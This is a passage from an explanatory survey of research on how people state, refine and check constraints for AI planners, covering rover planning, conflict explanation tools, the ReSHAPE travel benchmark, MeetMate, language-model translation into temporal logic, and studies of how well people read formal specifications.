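This may be an advantage for a rover team. Smith says the scientists' preferences depended heavily on the rover's current state, its resources and the other goals being considered, and changed as the scientists made discoveries. If a scientist moves a measurement to the afternoon because of that day's shadows, the planner should probably ignore that restriction the next day. A team that makes a new plan each day can discard the previous day's restrictions.

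A safety specification needs general rules, so somebody would have to work out what many of these one-off restrictions have in common. This is harder because the templates don't record the reasons for the restrictions.

### When the constraints conflict

Restrictions that are each reasonable may together leave no possible plan. Krarup and colleagues tested how adding restrictions affects a planner's ability to find plans. They took 30 standard problems about space station crews, lifts and air deliveries, and added up to twelve random restrictions to each, one at a time. The planner had five minutes for each version. It found plans for 20 of the problems even with all twelve restrictions. For the other ten, it stopped finding plans earlier, in one case after only two restrictions. The failures usually came from a single awkward restriction rather than a gradual increase in difficulty.

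These results are less encouraging than they sound, because the researchers discarded any question that made a problem provably impossible, so the figures don't show how often restrictions contradict each other. When the planner ran out of time, a plan might still have existed. Real objections could do better or worse than random ones, since people with a consistent aim might ask for compatible things, while scientists with different aims might not.

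When a planner reports only that it failed, the user has to guess which restriction to give up. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes a tool that identifies the conflict. The user lists plan properties, statements that are true or false of any given plan, such as "the same truck carries packages 0 and 2". The program then computes every minimal unsolvable set. Each is a group of properties that no plan can satisfy together, but dropping any one of them makes a plan possible.

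Their example has two trucks with three units of fuel each, five packages and eleven properties. The program finds ten minimal unsolvable sets. One is a simple pair: if the red truck avoids the road between the café and the packing station, the same truck can't carry packages 0 and 2. Another involves three properties:

- Package 1 reaches the green house.
- Package 3 reaches the orange house.
- The same truck carries packages 2 and 3.

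Any two of these constraints are compatible, so a person checking them in pairs would find no conflict. Many specifications would probably become unsatisfiable this way, with several people each adding a constraint that is harmless on its own.

If the user asks why the blue truck doesn't visit the café, the tool answers that a visit would mean either failing to deliver package 3 or using different trucks for packages 2 and 3. The user can then decide which requirement matters least.

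Giving up a property is easy enough when it is a preference, but some constraints shouldn't be traded away. The tool lets a user mark a property as a fixed goal that applies in every round, as Eifler and Hoffmann do for a priority package. This protects the property from an impatient user, but if two fixed goals conflict, someone still has to change one.

The list of properties has the same limits as the question templates. Users who know temporal logic can write any property that the notation allows, and everyone else fills in sentences that a domain expert has prepared. The tool can show that three stated wishes conflict, but it can reveal an unstated wish only by showing the user a plan that doesn't satisfy it.

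### Why people stopped asking

Both groups tested their tools in small user studies. Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers, including students, engineers, software developers and a copywriter, to imagine working in the warehouse. All of them could question the plan and see the alternatives. For ten of them, the tool also highlighted the differences between the plans and their costs.

Those ten asked an average of 5.1 questions over about 24 minutes, compared with 3.7 questions over 21 minutes in the other group. Their median rating of the explanations was 4 out of 5, compared with 3. The researchers report a highly significant difference, but their p-value is smaller than a test on 20 people would give for the same result, so they probably counted each answer as a separate observation. The study shows that people like to see what has changed between two plans. Every participant had the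 question tool, so the study can't show whether asking questions led to better plans.

We also can't tell why participants stopped asking questions. They could stop when they were satisfied with their understanding or when they no longer found the tool useful, and the researchers didn't track which. A user who stopped after five questions may therefore still have had objections.

Eifler and Hoffmann's study gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Its six participants were planning researchers from one group at Saarland University, all familiar with the method. Each property in the delivery example was worth 1 to 3 points, and participants had up to ten rounds to find the plan with the most points. Only three of the six could ask questions.

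All three participants who could ask questions reached 9 points, after 6.3 rounds on average. Of the three who couldn't, one gave up after five rounds, and the other two used all ten rounds and averaged 8.5 points. Questions seem to have helped people reach a similar score faster, although a study of six people can't establish much. But the maximum was 14 points, so the participants who could ask questions settled on a plan well below it, most likely with rounds to spare.

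The points also limit what the study can show about objections. Eifler and Hoffmann admit that using points contradicts their starting assumption that people's preferences are hard to elicit and don't fit a numerical score. They needed the points to give participants a goal. As a result, nobody in the study had to discover a preference by looking at a plan, the way Smith said people did in the rover meetings.

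### Questions in ordinary language

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses a chat interface instead of menus for the same kind of conflict analysis. One language model identifies the type of question the user is asking and the goals it concerns. A conventional program computes the answer, and another language model puts it into words. The system can also list minimal corrections, which are the smallest sets of goals that the user could drop to make a plan possible. For example, if cooking dinner clashes with taking the children to a match, dropping either one is a correction.

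The researchers gave 131 members of the public 15 minutes to plan a parent's afternoon. The 19 possible goals were each worth points, with 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections among them. About half used the chat, and the rest chose questions from a fixed list.

The two groups scored almost the same, with chat users averaging 20.8 out of 27 and the others 20.5. About one person in seven in each group found the best possible combination. Chat users rated their interface as more helpful and asked half as many questions, though one chat question could set off several queries to the program behind it.

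The researchers checked 100 of the chat questions by hand and found that the system had understood 91 correctly. Most of the failures were fairly harmless, such as an unnecessary request for clarification. Of all the questions, 62% came from buttons that suggested what to ask. The researchers had added these after a pilot study in which people often struggled to think of questions. An open text box therefore doesn't guarantee a wider range of objections, and suggested questions can influence which concerns people raise.

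Nobody is going to read 224 conflicts, so the language model also has to pick or summarise a few in its answers. The ones it mentions are likely to influence what the user gives up. Fouilhé and colleagues didn't measure whether its summaries were correct.

Their system can also accept new objections. A user could type "never bring kids shopping", and a language model would translate this into a temporal formula under which no child is ever at the shop. But the researchers switched this feature off for the study so that everyone faced the same problem. Participants couldn't add goals, and they saw only which goals each plan met, not the plan itself. The study therefore tested asking about known goals in ordinary language, but not whether people can look at a plan, object in their own words and get a constraint that matches what they meant.

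### Refusing a plan without a template

In all these systems, the user can still reject a plan for reasons that fit no template, because the formal constraints only help with the search.

Smith describes even more of this freedom on the International Space Station, where astronauts carry out the plans themselves. He says they don't readily tolerate stupidity or obvious inefficiency in a plan, and they may reorder tasks or substitute resources as they go. Planning software for the station has to allow for such changes. A rover has nobody on board to fix a plan, so people on Earth have to notice a bad one before they send it.

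## Travel and shopping plans: what a user's reactions add to a written request

The user studies of planning tools for warehouses and deliveries measured how people used the tools and how good a plan they reached, but not how good their constraints became. Zhang and colleagues measure the quality of the specification itself. In their ReSHAPE task, an AI agent takes a traveller's written request, consults the traveller and returns a revised specification. A separate planner, which never talks to the traveller, then searches for a plan that satisfies the specification. The researchers score both steps, so they can tell a bad specification from a bad search.

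### Why separate thresholds can't express a trade-off

Planning software usually treats a request as a list of conditions that must all hold. Suppose a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8. After seeing what is available, the traveller might accept places rated 3.3 if meals average under $30, but not if they cost $60.

Separate thresholds for rating and price cannot capture this traveller's preferences. The minimum rating must be no higher than 3.3 to include the cheap restaurants, and the price limit must be at least $60 to include the well-rated restaurants that charge that much. Together, those thresholds also allow mediocre restaurants at $60 a meal, which the traveller would reject. Tightening either one excludes restaurants the traveller wants.

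The agents in ReSHAPE can therefore write a condition in another form:

c or (c⁻ and d)

Here c is the original condition, c⁻ is a relaxed version of it, and d is a condition on something else that makes up for the relaxation. For this traveller, c is a rating of at least 3.8, c⁻ is a rating of at least 3.3, and d is an average meal price under $30.

The same form would work for the night nurse's case. The delivery robot could have a noise limit of 40 decibels, or 45 when carrying urgent blood. But somebody has to discover that exception before anyone can write it down.

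### A simulated traveller with hidden preferences

To score a specification exactly, the researchers need to know whether the traveller would accept each possible plan. A typical trip in the study has about 12 trillion possible plans, so the researchers simulate the traveller.

Each simulated traveller has a hidden profile of six preferences, such as cheap meals or a highly rated room, each of low, medium or high importance. A formula uses the profile to assign a utility U(p) to any plan p. A plan gains utility where it beats the traveller's expectations and loses utility where it falls short, and more important preferences count for more. Overspending by a tenth of the budget barely lowers utility, but spending twice the budget lowers it a great deal.

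The traveller accepts a plan if its utility is at least a threshold τ and it doesn't violate the deal-breaker, one condition in the request that nothing can offset. The agent isn't told which condition is the deal-breaker. The threshold is the utility of the best plan the original request allows, minus a tolerance of 0.05.

The agent gets ten units of feedback. It uses one unit each time it asks about an attribute or shows a plan. Browsing the options and editing the specification use none. The hidden profile determines every answer, and a language model that can't see the profile puts the answer into words.

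This traveller gives a reason for rejecting a plan only if the plan violates the deal-breaker. Otherwise, the traveller mentions, at most, something they liked. Most objections in the study therefore come without a reason. A real reviewer who explained their objections might give the agent much more useful information.

### Weighted precision and recall

The scores correspond to the two kinds of error. Precision is the share of the admitted plans that the traveller would accept, so false admissions lower it. Recall is the share of the acceptable plans that the specification admits, so false exclusions lower it. Zhang and colleagues weight each plan by its distance from the acceptance threshold:

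w(p) = |U(p) − τ|

With w(X) as the total weight of a set of plans X, the scores for a specification C are:

precision = w(S(C) ∩ A) / w(S(C))

recall = w(S(C) ∩ A) / w(A)

Wrongly excluding a plan that the traveller would love carries a larger penalty than excluding one they would barely accept. Weighted F1 is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is high only if both are. All three scores range from 0 to 100.

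### What one correct trade-off is worth

The researchers built 88 travel tasks and 87 shopping tasks from existing planning benchmarks. For each task, a program found a trade-off available among the options, then built a user who would accept it but whose request didn't mention it. Adding that one trade-off to the request produced a reference specification.

In travel, the planner delivered an acceptable plan on 12% of tasks when working from the initial request and 55% when working from the reference. With all the conditions dropped, its success rate was only 8%. In shopping, the trade-off raised the rate from 26% to 38%, and a second planner's rate rose from 22% to 57%.

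These gains are partly due to the program keeping only tasks in which the trade-off led to a noticeably better plan. It also adjusted some travel tasks that failed this test at first. The results show how much worse a plan can be when a trade-off is missing, but not how many real requests are missing one.

Zhang and colleagues then tested AI agents that could choose how to use the feedback. In the travel tasks, none of the fourteen agents had a recall above 32, compared with 54 for the reference. In shopping, none of the eight agents exceeded about 13, compared with 53. Three quarters of the travel agents' actions were asking questions or checking plans on their own, and about a tenth were showing the user a plan.

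### Showing plans against asking questions

The agents that showed more plans from outside the current specification also recovered more acceptable plans, but this could mean that better models do both. The researchers therefore gave one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, four fixed procedures for the travel tasks. In Ask-before-Plan, the agent asks about single attributes. In Self-Directed Revision, it checks plans without consulting the traveller. In Exception Probing, it shows one excluded plan at a time, and in Trade-off Probing, it shows pairs of excluded plans to test a guess about what the traveller would trade.

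| Specification | Precision | Recall | Weighted F1 | Tasks with an acceptable plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial request | 12.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 12% |
| After Ask-before-Plan | 14.7 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 22% |
| After Self-Directed Revision | 6.9 | 22.9 | 3.5 | 19% |
| After Exception Probing | 14.2 | 43.6 | 15.0 | 35% |
| After Trade-off Probing | 14.6 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 26% |
| Reference, with the correct trade-off | 26.5 | 53.8 | 21.5 | 55% |

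(Each score is an average over the 88 tasks, so the F1 column isn't the harmonic mean of the two columns before it.)

Showing excluded plans clearly did better than asking questions, and a repeat with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same ordering. But the agent could ask only which direction the traveller preferred on one attribute, or how important that attribute was. It couldn't ask, "Would you accept a lower rating if meals cost half as much?" The agents that chose their own approach had the same restriction. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a direct question about a trade-off would work.

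Some evidence from real people suggests that direct questions have limits. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were imagining buying. Participants could answer each question or ask for examples or a technical explanation. All of them asked for help at least once. After asking for examples, they stated a preference 85% of the time, although the study didn't test whether they would have kept that preference.

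*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011) tested two versions of a search tool on students looking for housing. One version also suggested flats chosen to bring out preferences the students hadn't stated. Students who used that version ended up with more complete lists of preferences, and more of them found the flat they liked best.

Some limits are easy to state in advance. The trip planner in *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) has users enter the total trip time themselves, on the grounds that people usually know such values. That seems true of total time when someone has a flight to catch, but less true of a minimum restaurant rating.

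Trying to say everything at the start may not be enough either. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) simulated principals, parents and other people with a stake in when schools start. The scheduling agent found their best timetable in 65% of conversations, but in only 17% of single exchanges, where the simulated person tried to give all the relevant information up front. Like ReSHAPE's results, these depend on how the researchers built the simulation.

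### How a trip to Savannah produced the wrong rule

One of Zhang and colleagues' travel tasks shows how a reaction to a plan can turn into the wrong constraint. Two people want to spend three days in Savannah on $1,400. Their request limits restaurants to an average of two listed cuisines, a limit that only three of the 23 available restaurants meet. According to the hidden profile, the traveller cares little about the number of cuisines but a lot about meal prices.

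Ask-before-Plan used all ten units on questions. The answers correctly showed that the traveller generally prefers fewer cuisines, but not that they would accept more cuisines if the meals were cheaper. The agent submitted the request unchanged.

In Trade-off Probing, the agent guessed that the traveller would accept up to four cuisines if the restaurants were rated at least 4.0. It showed the traveller two plans that differed only in their restaurants, and the traveller accepted the one with better ratings and rejected the other. The agent then wrote its guess into the specification.

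But the restaurants in the accepted plan were also cheaper, at about $51 a meal compared with $64. The test couldn't separate the two explanations, and the agent had chosen the wrong one. The traveller would still accept 54% of the plans that satisfied the agent's revised specification.

Exception Probing did best on this trip, although it found no trade-off. It loosened two thresholds, allowing four cuisines and raising the budget to $1,538. The traveller accepted one plan but complained about the food, because two of the three restaurants listed fast food. The agent raised the budget limit but did not address the complaint.

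Trade-off Probing ended with a meaningful trade-off in only 28 of the 88 tasks, even though it instructed the agent to look for one. That count is generous and includes the Savannah rule, because a trade-off qualified if it involved two attributes the traveller cared about and limited each in the right direction, whether or not the traveller would exchange one for the other. In those 28 tasks, the method had higher precision than Exception Probing (20.4 against 15.1). In the other 60, its F1 was lower than Exception Probing's, so it worked well only when the agent had a reasonable guess to test.

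### Why precision stayed low

Exception Probing reverses the basic refinement loop by showing the traveller only excluded plans until none remain. If the traveller accepts one, the agent has found a false exclusion, while a rejection means the specification was right to exclude it. Neither answer can reveal a false admission, because the plan shown was excluded.

Exception Probing raised recall from 0.8 to 43.6, but precision only from 12.5 to 14.2. An accepted plan shows that a threshold was too strict for that plan, but the agent tended to relax it for every plan. The traveller accepted the planner's choice on 35% of tasks, which is within the 31% to 36% range that the same model achieved when it could choose its own approach.

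Acceptance also stopped improving after about four units of feedback, although recall kept rising. The planner has to deliver only one plan, so once the specification allows enough good plans, adding more makes little difference, and the bad plans it allows matter more. Anyone who looked only at the delivered plans would conclude that feedback had stopped helping, even though the traveller was still accepting plans that the specification had excluded.

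Zhang and colleagues recommend using the early feedback to find wrongly excluded plans and the later feedback to keep out bad ones. This is sensible, but they haven't tested it, because none of their four procedures makes that switch.

The scores would be worrying for a safety specification. Even with the correct trade-off, plans the traveller would reject made up nearly three quarters of the admitted weight on average, and more than nine tenths in the median travel task.

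### The check against human participants

Twenty students judged some of the trade-offs in the travel tasks. Each saw six descriptions of a traveller and, for each one, chose between a plan that satisfied the request and one that didn't. In half the cases, the plan that didn't satisfy the request offered something the traveller cared about in return. In the other half, it offered something the description called unimportant.

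The students chose the plan outside the request in 70% of the first kind of case and 18% of the second. Their choices matched the simulated traveller's 76% of the time. No fixed set of answers could have matched their choices more often, because the students disagreed with each other.

The check supports the formula for weighing preferences. But the students applied a written profile to someone else's trip, so none of them had to discover what they wanted. The simulated traveller's preferences are also fixed, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real people may judge similar plans inconsistently.

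Each task also contains only one planted trade-off, whereas a real request might hide several that affect each other. The researchers score a specification on the same restaurants, flights and hotels that the agent used to write it, and don't test it on new ones. A rule that happens to separate good plans from bad ones in that set therefore scores as well as a rule that captures the traveller's real trade-off. The Savannah rule about ratings, for example, might fail in a city where the best restaurants are expensive.

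### Meeting times and real objections

In *I Want It That Way*, Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) used a meeting scheduler called MeetMate to study how real people react to suggestions. Before building it, they asked 64 employees of a large technology company to keep diaries of how they responded to meeting times that an existing calendar tool suggested. Just over half of the 211 preferences in the diaries concerned the day or time. Others involved picking up a child, having a break between meetings and ensuring that particular colleagues could attend.

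Many of these preferences depended on facts that weren't in the calendar, such as a colleague's real working hours. The calendar is MeetMate's world model, so the scheduler can't apply a condition about a school run that isn't recorded there. One of MeetMate's components checks whether the system has the data to apply a new constraint, but in tests it was right only about 80% of the time.

MeetMate suggests a time, and the user accepts it or types an objection. A language model turns the objection into a short Python function that returns true or false for any meeting time, and adds the function to a ranked list of constraints. The scheduler then looks for the time that best satisfies the list. Users can later ask MeetMate to drop a constraint or change its rank.

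Because the constraints are ranked, meeting several minor ones can't make up for breaking a more important one. To express a trade-off, the user would have to describe it and the language model would have to put it into a single function.

Ten people then tried MeetMate on invented calendars. One participant said throughout the session that they wanted the first time when all required attendees were free, but admitted at the end that they wouldn't take a late-afternoon slot after starting work at 7 a.m. Another wanted a 15-minute break after two hours of back-to-back meetings. When the researchers asked whether this was a general rule, the participant said they would drop it if the rest of the day was free or if one of the meetings only required listening. A system that had recorded the break as a fixed rule would have excluded times this person would accept.

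The researchers counted 14 errors by the language model during these sessions. In six of them, the model wrote incorrect code. For example, when someone asked for a meeting after 11 a.m., the code required it to start before 11. In two others, the code didn't match what the user meant by a word. One participant thought "afternoon" meant starting after 1 p.m., but the code accepted any meeting that ended after noon.

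The study used GPT-3, and current models would probably reverse fewer inequalities. Even with better coding, the system will still need to prompt users to clarify what they mean by "afternoon".

Participants couldn't see the code or the list of constraints, so they had to guess what had gone wrong. One asked for a meeting within 24 hours, got an odd suggestion because an inequality was reversed, and attributed it to something else. Another typed the same preference in four different ways. Several assumed that they had phrased something badly.

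Lawless and colleagues didn't report success rates, because they designed the tasks to provoke reactions and push the system to its limits. The sessions are therefore good evidence that real people discover preferences while looking at suggestions, but they don't show that the resulting constraints lead to better meetings.

MeetMate also preserves the user's informal veto, since it doesn't book a meeting until somebody clicks "Schedule". The simulated traveller in ReSHAPE can't veto the final plan, because the planner delivers it without an approval step.

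## Temporal logic: whether reviewers can check the constraint written for them

Showing MeetMate's users their constraints would help them find mistakes only if they can tell which plans a constraint allows. Researchers have tested whether people can do this when the constraint is written in temporal logic, a notation for the order and timing of events. An engineer might use it to write the night nurse's rule.

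### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a plan as a sequence of moments. At each moment, simple statements such as "night" (it is night) and "ward" (the robot is in the ward) are either true or false. A night ban looks like this:

G(night → ¬ward)

G stands for "always", the arrow for "if … then", and ¬ for "not". The formula means "always, if it is night, the robot is not in the ward", and the 3 a.m. delivery breaks it.

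Suppose the engineer puts the brackets somewhere else:

(G night) → (G ¬ward)

This means "if it is always night, the robot is never in the ward". Any plan that runs into the morning satisfies it, even if the robot repeatedly crosses the ward at 3 a.m., because it isn't always night during that plan.

F means "eventually", and its order relative to G matters too. For a robot that works indefinitely, G F bay requires it to keep returning to its charging bay, while F G bay requires it to park there at some point and never leave. A robot that recharges after every delivery satisfies G F bay but not F G bay.

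U means "until", but not in quite the same sense as the English word. The formula (¬ward) U cleared keeps the robot out of the ward until the nurse clears it to enter. It also requires her to clear it at some point, so a plan in which she never does breaks the rule, even if the robot stays outside all night. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) found signs that even experienced users misread "until", for instance by assuming that the awaited event may never come.

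### Letting a language model write the formula

Few nurses will learn this notation, so somebody has to translate for them. Krarup and colleagues avoid the problem by having the user pick a restriction from templates. *U-Define* lets people type a rule in ordinary language and mark it as hard (no plan may break it) or soft (a preference).

A language model translates each hard rule into LTL. The system then turns the formula back into English, and the user accepts or deletes it. U-Define then generates three plans. A model checker, a program that searches a formal model for violations, tests them against the hard rules, and a language model rates them from one to five stars on the soft ones. The user picks a plan, comments on it or changes the rules, and the system plans again. The system also lists plans that break hard rules, so the user still has the final choice.

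The designers report an accuracy of 83.12% for the translation into LTL. This figure measures how closely the text of 36 translated rules matched formulas that the designers had written themselves, not the share of correct formulas. Text similarity is a poor guide to meaning. Deleting the ¬ from the night ban leaves about 94% of the text unchanged, but the rule then requires the robot to spend every night in the ward.

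The designers found no mistakes in "always", "eventually" or "until". Most errors were in the names of events, such as "mom_external_battery_charger" instead of "mom_takes_battery_charger". They consider these easy to fix, but until somebody fixes them, a checker looking for one name may miss an event recorded under another. Four formulas lacked a logical connection. One rule required the cook to get a snack while cooking, but its formula only required a snack at some point, so a snack after dinner would satisfy it.

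The plan must also be translated, since the model checker can't process English. The similarity for this translation was 97.4%, but in one plan the step of dicing tomatoes became "prepping_mixing" instead of "chopping_cutting", so a rule about chopping would not have applied to it.

U-Define relied on a small fine-tuned model for the rules and on GPT-4 for everything else, and newer models probably do better. Results elsewhere vary a lot with the model and the requirement:

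- In *LTLGuard* (2026), a tool that supports small models with examples and grammar checks, one model produced valid syntax 92.8% of the time but the right meaning only 38.5% of the time. A larger model reached 78.6% on meaning.
- *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) used 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. One typical error was to treat "unless" as a simple "not". In another case, GPT-4o left out an "if … then" and based its later attempts on the faulty formula.
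- Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tried six more recent models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 requirements from software documents. They judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand and concluded that such models are becoming viable assistants for this work.

A program can catch some of these mistakes. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) checks separately whether a formula parses, whether any sequence of events could satisfy it, and whether it is trivially true. To test whether the formula has the right meaning, the researchers compare it with a reference they have already verified, but no such reference exists for a new objection from a nurse.

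So the user has to judge the meaning, and U-Define's studies didn't measure how often people noticed a wrong translation. Twelve people planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party, with and without each type of constraint. They rated the full system as more useful and satisfying than a version with no constraints, and needed fewer rounds of revision. Six were especially frustrated when the system misread a hard rule or missed a violation, and one called its repeated failure on a single rule a "deal breaker".

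Five of the twelve changed a preference from soft to hard after seeing a plan that didn't satisfy it, which is an example of the refinement loop. In a second study, six professionals planned their own work, and most relied on hard rules for things like budgets and deadlines. They found soft constraints harder to put into words and often left them blank. They also thought soft constraints mattered less, but a nurse's unease about a robot in a dark corridor might also be left out of the specification because it is hard to put into words.

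### What happened when people read the constraints

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell what a formal specification allows. They used signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical measurements to LTL. Their 62 participants included members of the public and people from formal methods research groups.

Each participant saw the map for a simple game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 cases, with the specification shown as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

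On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that a win was guaranteed would have scored about 50%.

The mistakes also tended to be the dangerous kind. People usually recognised a good specification, but when a specification allowed a losing plan, they missed this more often than they noticed it. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants found one winning plan and stopped looking.

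The English version didn't significantly improve accuracy, although people preferred it. This is discouraging for U-Define's habit of translating formulas back into English, but not decisive. The text in the study replaced symbols with words one by one, and a language model could explain a rule more naturally. (It could also describe what the user probably meant instead of what the formula requires.)

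Scores rose with familiarity with formal methods, but the correlation was only 0.28. The 13 participants who knew the field well were highly confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

The game was new to all the participants, while a nurse knows her ward. But they had an advantage over her, because the researchers told them exactly what counted as winning.

Siu later joined a team that tried to improve people's performance by having them work through examples. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 people to judge ten specifications each, this time with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. One group just read the specification. The other two had to draw three winning plans before calling a specification valid, or one losing plan before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, the software rejected any plan that broke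 the specification.

Accuracy was 62% for people who only read and 66% and 67% for the two groups that drew plans, a difference that could easily be chance. Guessing would give 50%. Drawing plans increased the time people took from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. The researchers acknowledge that a single session may be too short for the training to work.

The plans that people drew may explain the failure. When a specification allowed a loss, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn plans that satisfied it. They understood the constraints well enough to find three winning plans, and then concluded that all plans would win. One participant had a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could look for plans that satisfy the specification but lose, and show them to the reviewer.

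### Judging single cases against writing rules

If people can't read constraints reliably, they could instead judge one situation at a time. Mandel, Best and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Keep It Safe*, tested this with paid online workers, using Riddle Books, a game that teaches children to draw diagrams for maths problems. An AI system would choose hints for children who were stuck, and the workers had to prevent it from showing misleading ones. About 100 hints and 540 situations made some 54,000 combinations.

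In the case-by-case version, a worker saw a child's diagram and a hint, and said whether the hint applied. Precision was the share of approved combinations that one of the researchers judged safe without knowing which version each came from.

| Experiment | What workers did | Precision | Approvals checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judged single cases | 27% | 37 |
| 1 | The same, with decoy hints to filter out careless workers | 61% | 9 |
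| 2 | Judged single cases, with decoys | 30% | 23 |
| 2 | The same, and explained every approval | 87% | 15 |
| 3 | Judged single cases with decoys, and explained every approval | 73% | 11 |
| 4 | Judged single cases, with decoys | 24% | 98 |
| 4 | Wrote rules | 41% | 102 |

The low scores show that single cases aren't necessarily easy. More training didn't help. Requiring a written explanation for every "yes" but not for a "no" did seem to help, and it made approval more work than rejection. The samples are tiny, but the result held up in a second experiment.

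For the rule version, workers built a rule for each hint from dropdown menus, such as "the action applies to a state if…". A button showed them examples of situations that the rule included and excluded. Seven workers produced 1,246 approvals this way. For about the same total pay, 26 workers who judged single cases produced 269.

Mandel and colleagues conclude that rules are more efficient and at least as accurate. The gain in efficiency is clear, but the gain in precision is less certain because a single bad rule can produce dozens of wrong approvals, and their significance test treats each approval as independent. They also left the explanation requirement out of the fourth experiment, although it had produced the best results for single cases. Since every rule writer could see examples, we can't tell how much the examples contributed.

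Even with rules, more than half of the approved hints were unsafe. The reviewers were paid by the task and didn't know the game, so a nurse judging a robot on her own ward should do much better.

### Checking a constraint by the plans it changes

Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example plans alongside a specification, and asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. We can combine these ideas by showing the reviewer only plans that a change of constraint affects. If C is the old specification and C′ the new one, there are two sets to look at:

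newly allowed = plans in S(C′) but not in S(C)

newly forbidden = plans in S(C) but not in S(C′)

Suppose the hospital replaces the night ban on Ward 4 with the 40-decibel cap. A silent robot can now park in the dark corridor from midnight, and a noisy robot can no longer pass a patient napping after lunch. The nurse can judge both plans without reading a formula. If the engineer only adds a constraint, no new plans become allowed, so the nurse should look at the newly forbidden ones, which might include an urgent blood delivery.

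The best evidence for this approach comes from programming, where a tool called TiCoder helps people check code written by a language model. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to find the elements that two lists share. TiCoder generates several candidate programs and looks for an input that makes them produce different outputs. Given the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], some programs return [2] and others return [2, 2]. TiCoder asks the user whether [2, 2] is right, and if the user says no, it discards the programs that keep duplicates.

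Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) found in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* that TiCoder needed an average of 1.7 questions on one set of benchmark problems and 1.5 on another to reach a test that matched the user's intent. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly evaluated 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it, and found the work less demanding. A nurse would probably not see gains this large, because a plan takes longer to judge than a short list of numbers.

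TiCoder also accepts a third answer, "undefined", which users can give if the program should never receive such an input (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024, *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*). A nurse could give a similar answer for a plan that couldn't happen on her ward, which would point to a mistake in the world model instead of the constraint.

A related method tests a specification by altering correct results. In an example Lahiri describes, expert reviewers had labelled a specification for the same shared-elements problem "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Automated testing showed that an empty result would always pass, because nothing required the result to include all the shared elements. For a delivery robot, a program could take an accepted plan, move the trip from 3 p.m. to 3 a.m., and check whether the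 specification still allows it.

Roy and Huang (2026) apply the idea to LTL itself in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. Their program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the user's answers so far, sometimes millions. It then compares two formulas, generates a sequence of events that satisfies only one, and asks the user whether the sequence is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one formula. If exactly the same sequences satisfy both formulas, the program drops one without asking.

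In their example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up another. One candidate formula requires only that a delivery follows every pickup. The program shows the user a sequence in which the robot picks up two objects in a row and then makes a delivery, and the user rejects that sequence. The program finds the right formula after 16 labelled sequences if the user first gives it a hint in ordinary language, and after 20 otherwise.

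Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. When the program compared all the candidates, it found every target, and after ten initial examples it needed fewer than seven questions on average. But the user was simulated and always answered correctly. With a real person, one mistaken answer would permanently eliminate the right formula. The nurse could reject a sequence without giving a reason, but the program would then look for a formula that fits her answer, even if the formulas can't express her reason.

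### Plans that never come up

Methods that look for disagreement between candidate constraints can't find a plan that all of them allow or all of them forbid. For example, all three original constraints for the nurse allow the robot to wait outside the ward door and beep quietly, so a program comparing them would never show her that plan.

More candidates would help only if one of them forbade the beeping. Roy and Huang's program builds its formulas from a fixed list of statements. If none of these mentions beeping, every formula treats a beeping robot and a silent one alike, so even comparing all the candidates won't find the right constraint.

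TiCoder has a similar limitation because it depends on which programs a language model generates. If they all contain the same misinterpretation of the request, they agree, and TiCoder produces no question for the user. Lahiri also warns that generating enough different programs takes a lot of computation for larger pieces of code.

Altering accepted plans could produce the case of the beeping robot, because this method doesn't require a candidate constraint that forbids the altered plan. A program can easily add a ten-minute wait outside a door, provided that the world model includes the beeping. But the program could make thousands of other changes to the same plan, and somebody has to decide which few the nurse will see.

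## Simulated driving: judging outcomes inside a learned world model

The nurse has to imagine the effects of a written plan. "Wait ten minutes outside Ward 4" sounds harmless unless she realizes that the beeping could wake patients. Some researchers therefore show people a simulation of what would happen and ask them to judge the outcome. This lets them learn that a person objects to waking a patient or driving a car off a cliff without either happening.

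Simulation is especially useful for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Without a simulator, the program must take dangerous actions, such as driving off a cliff, to learn that they are bad. The methods described here train a reward model on people's judgments of simulated clips, rather than turning objections into written constraints. The reward model is a neural network that predicts how good or bad a person would consider each moment.

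### Inventing clips worth judging

The approach began with ReQueST, an algorithm that Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) describe in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. They reasoned that users can't anticipate everything an AI system might do, so a reward written in advance will probably cover only common situations.

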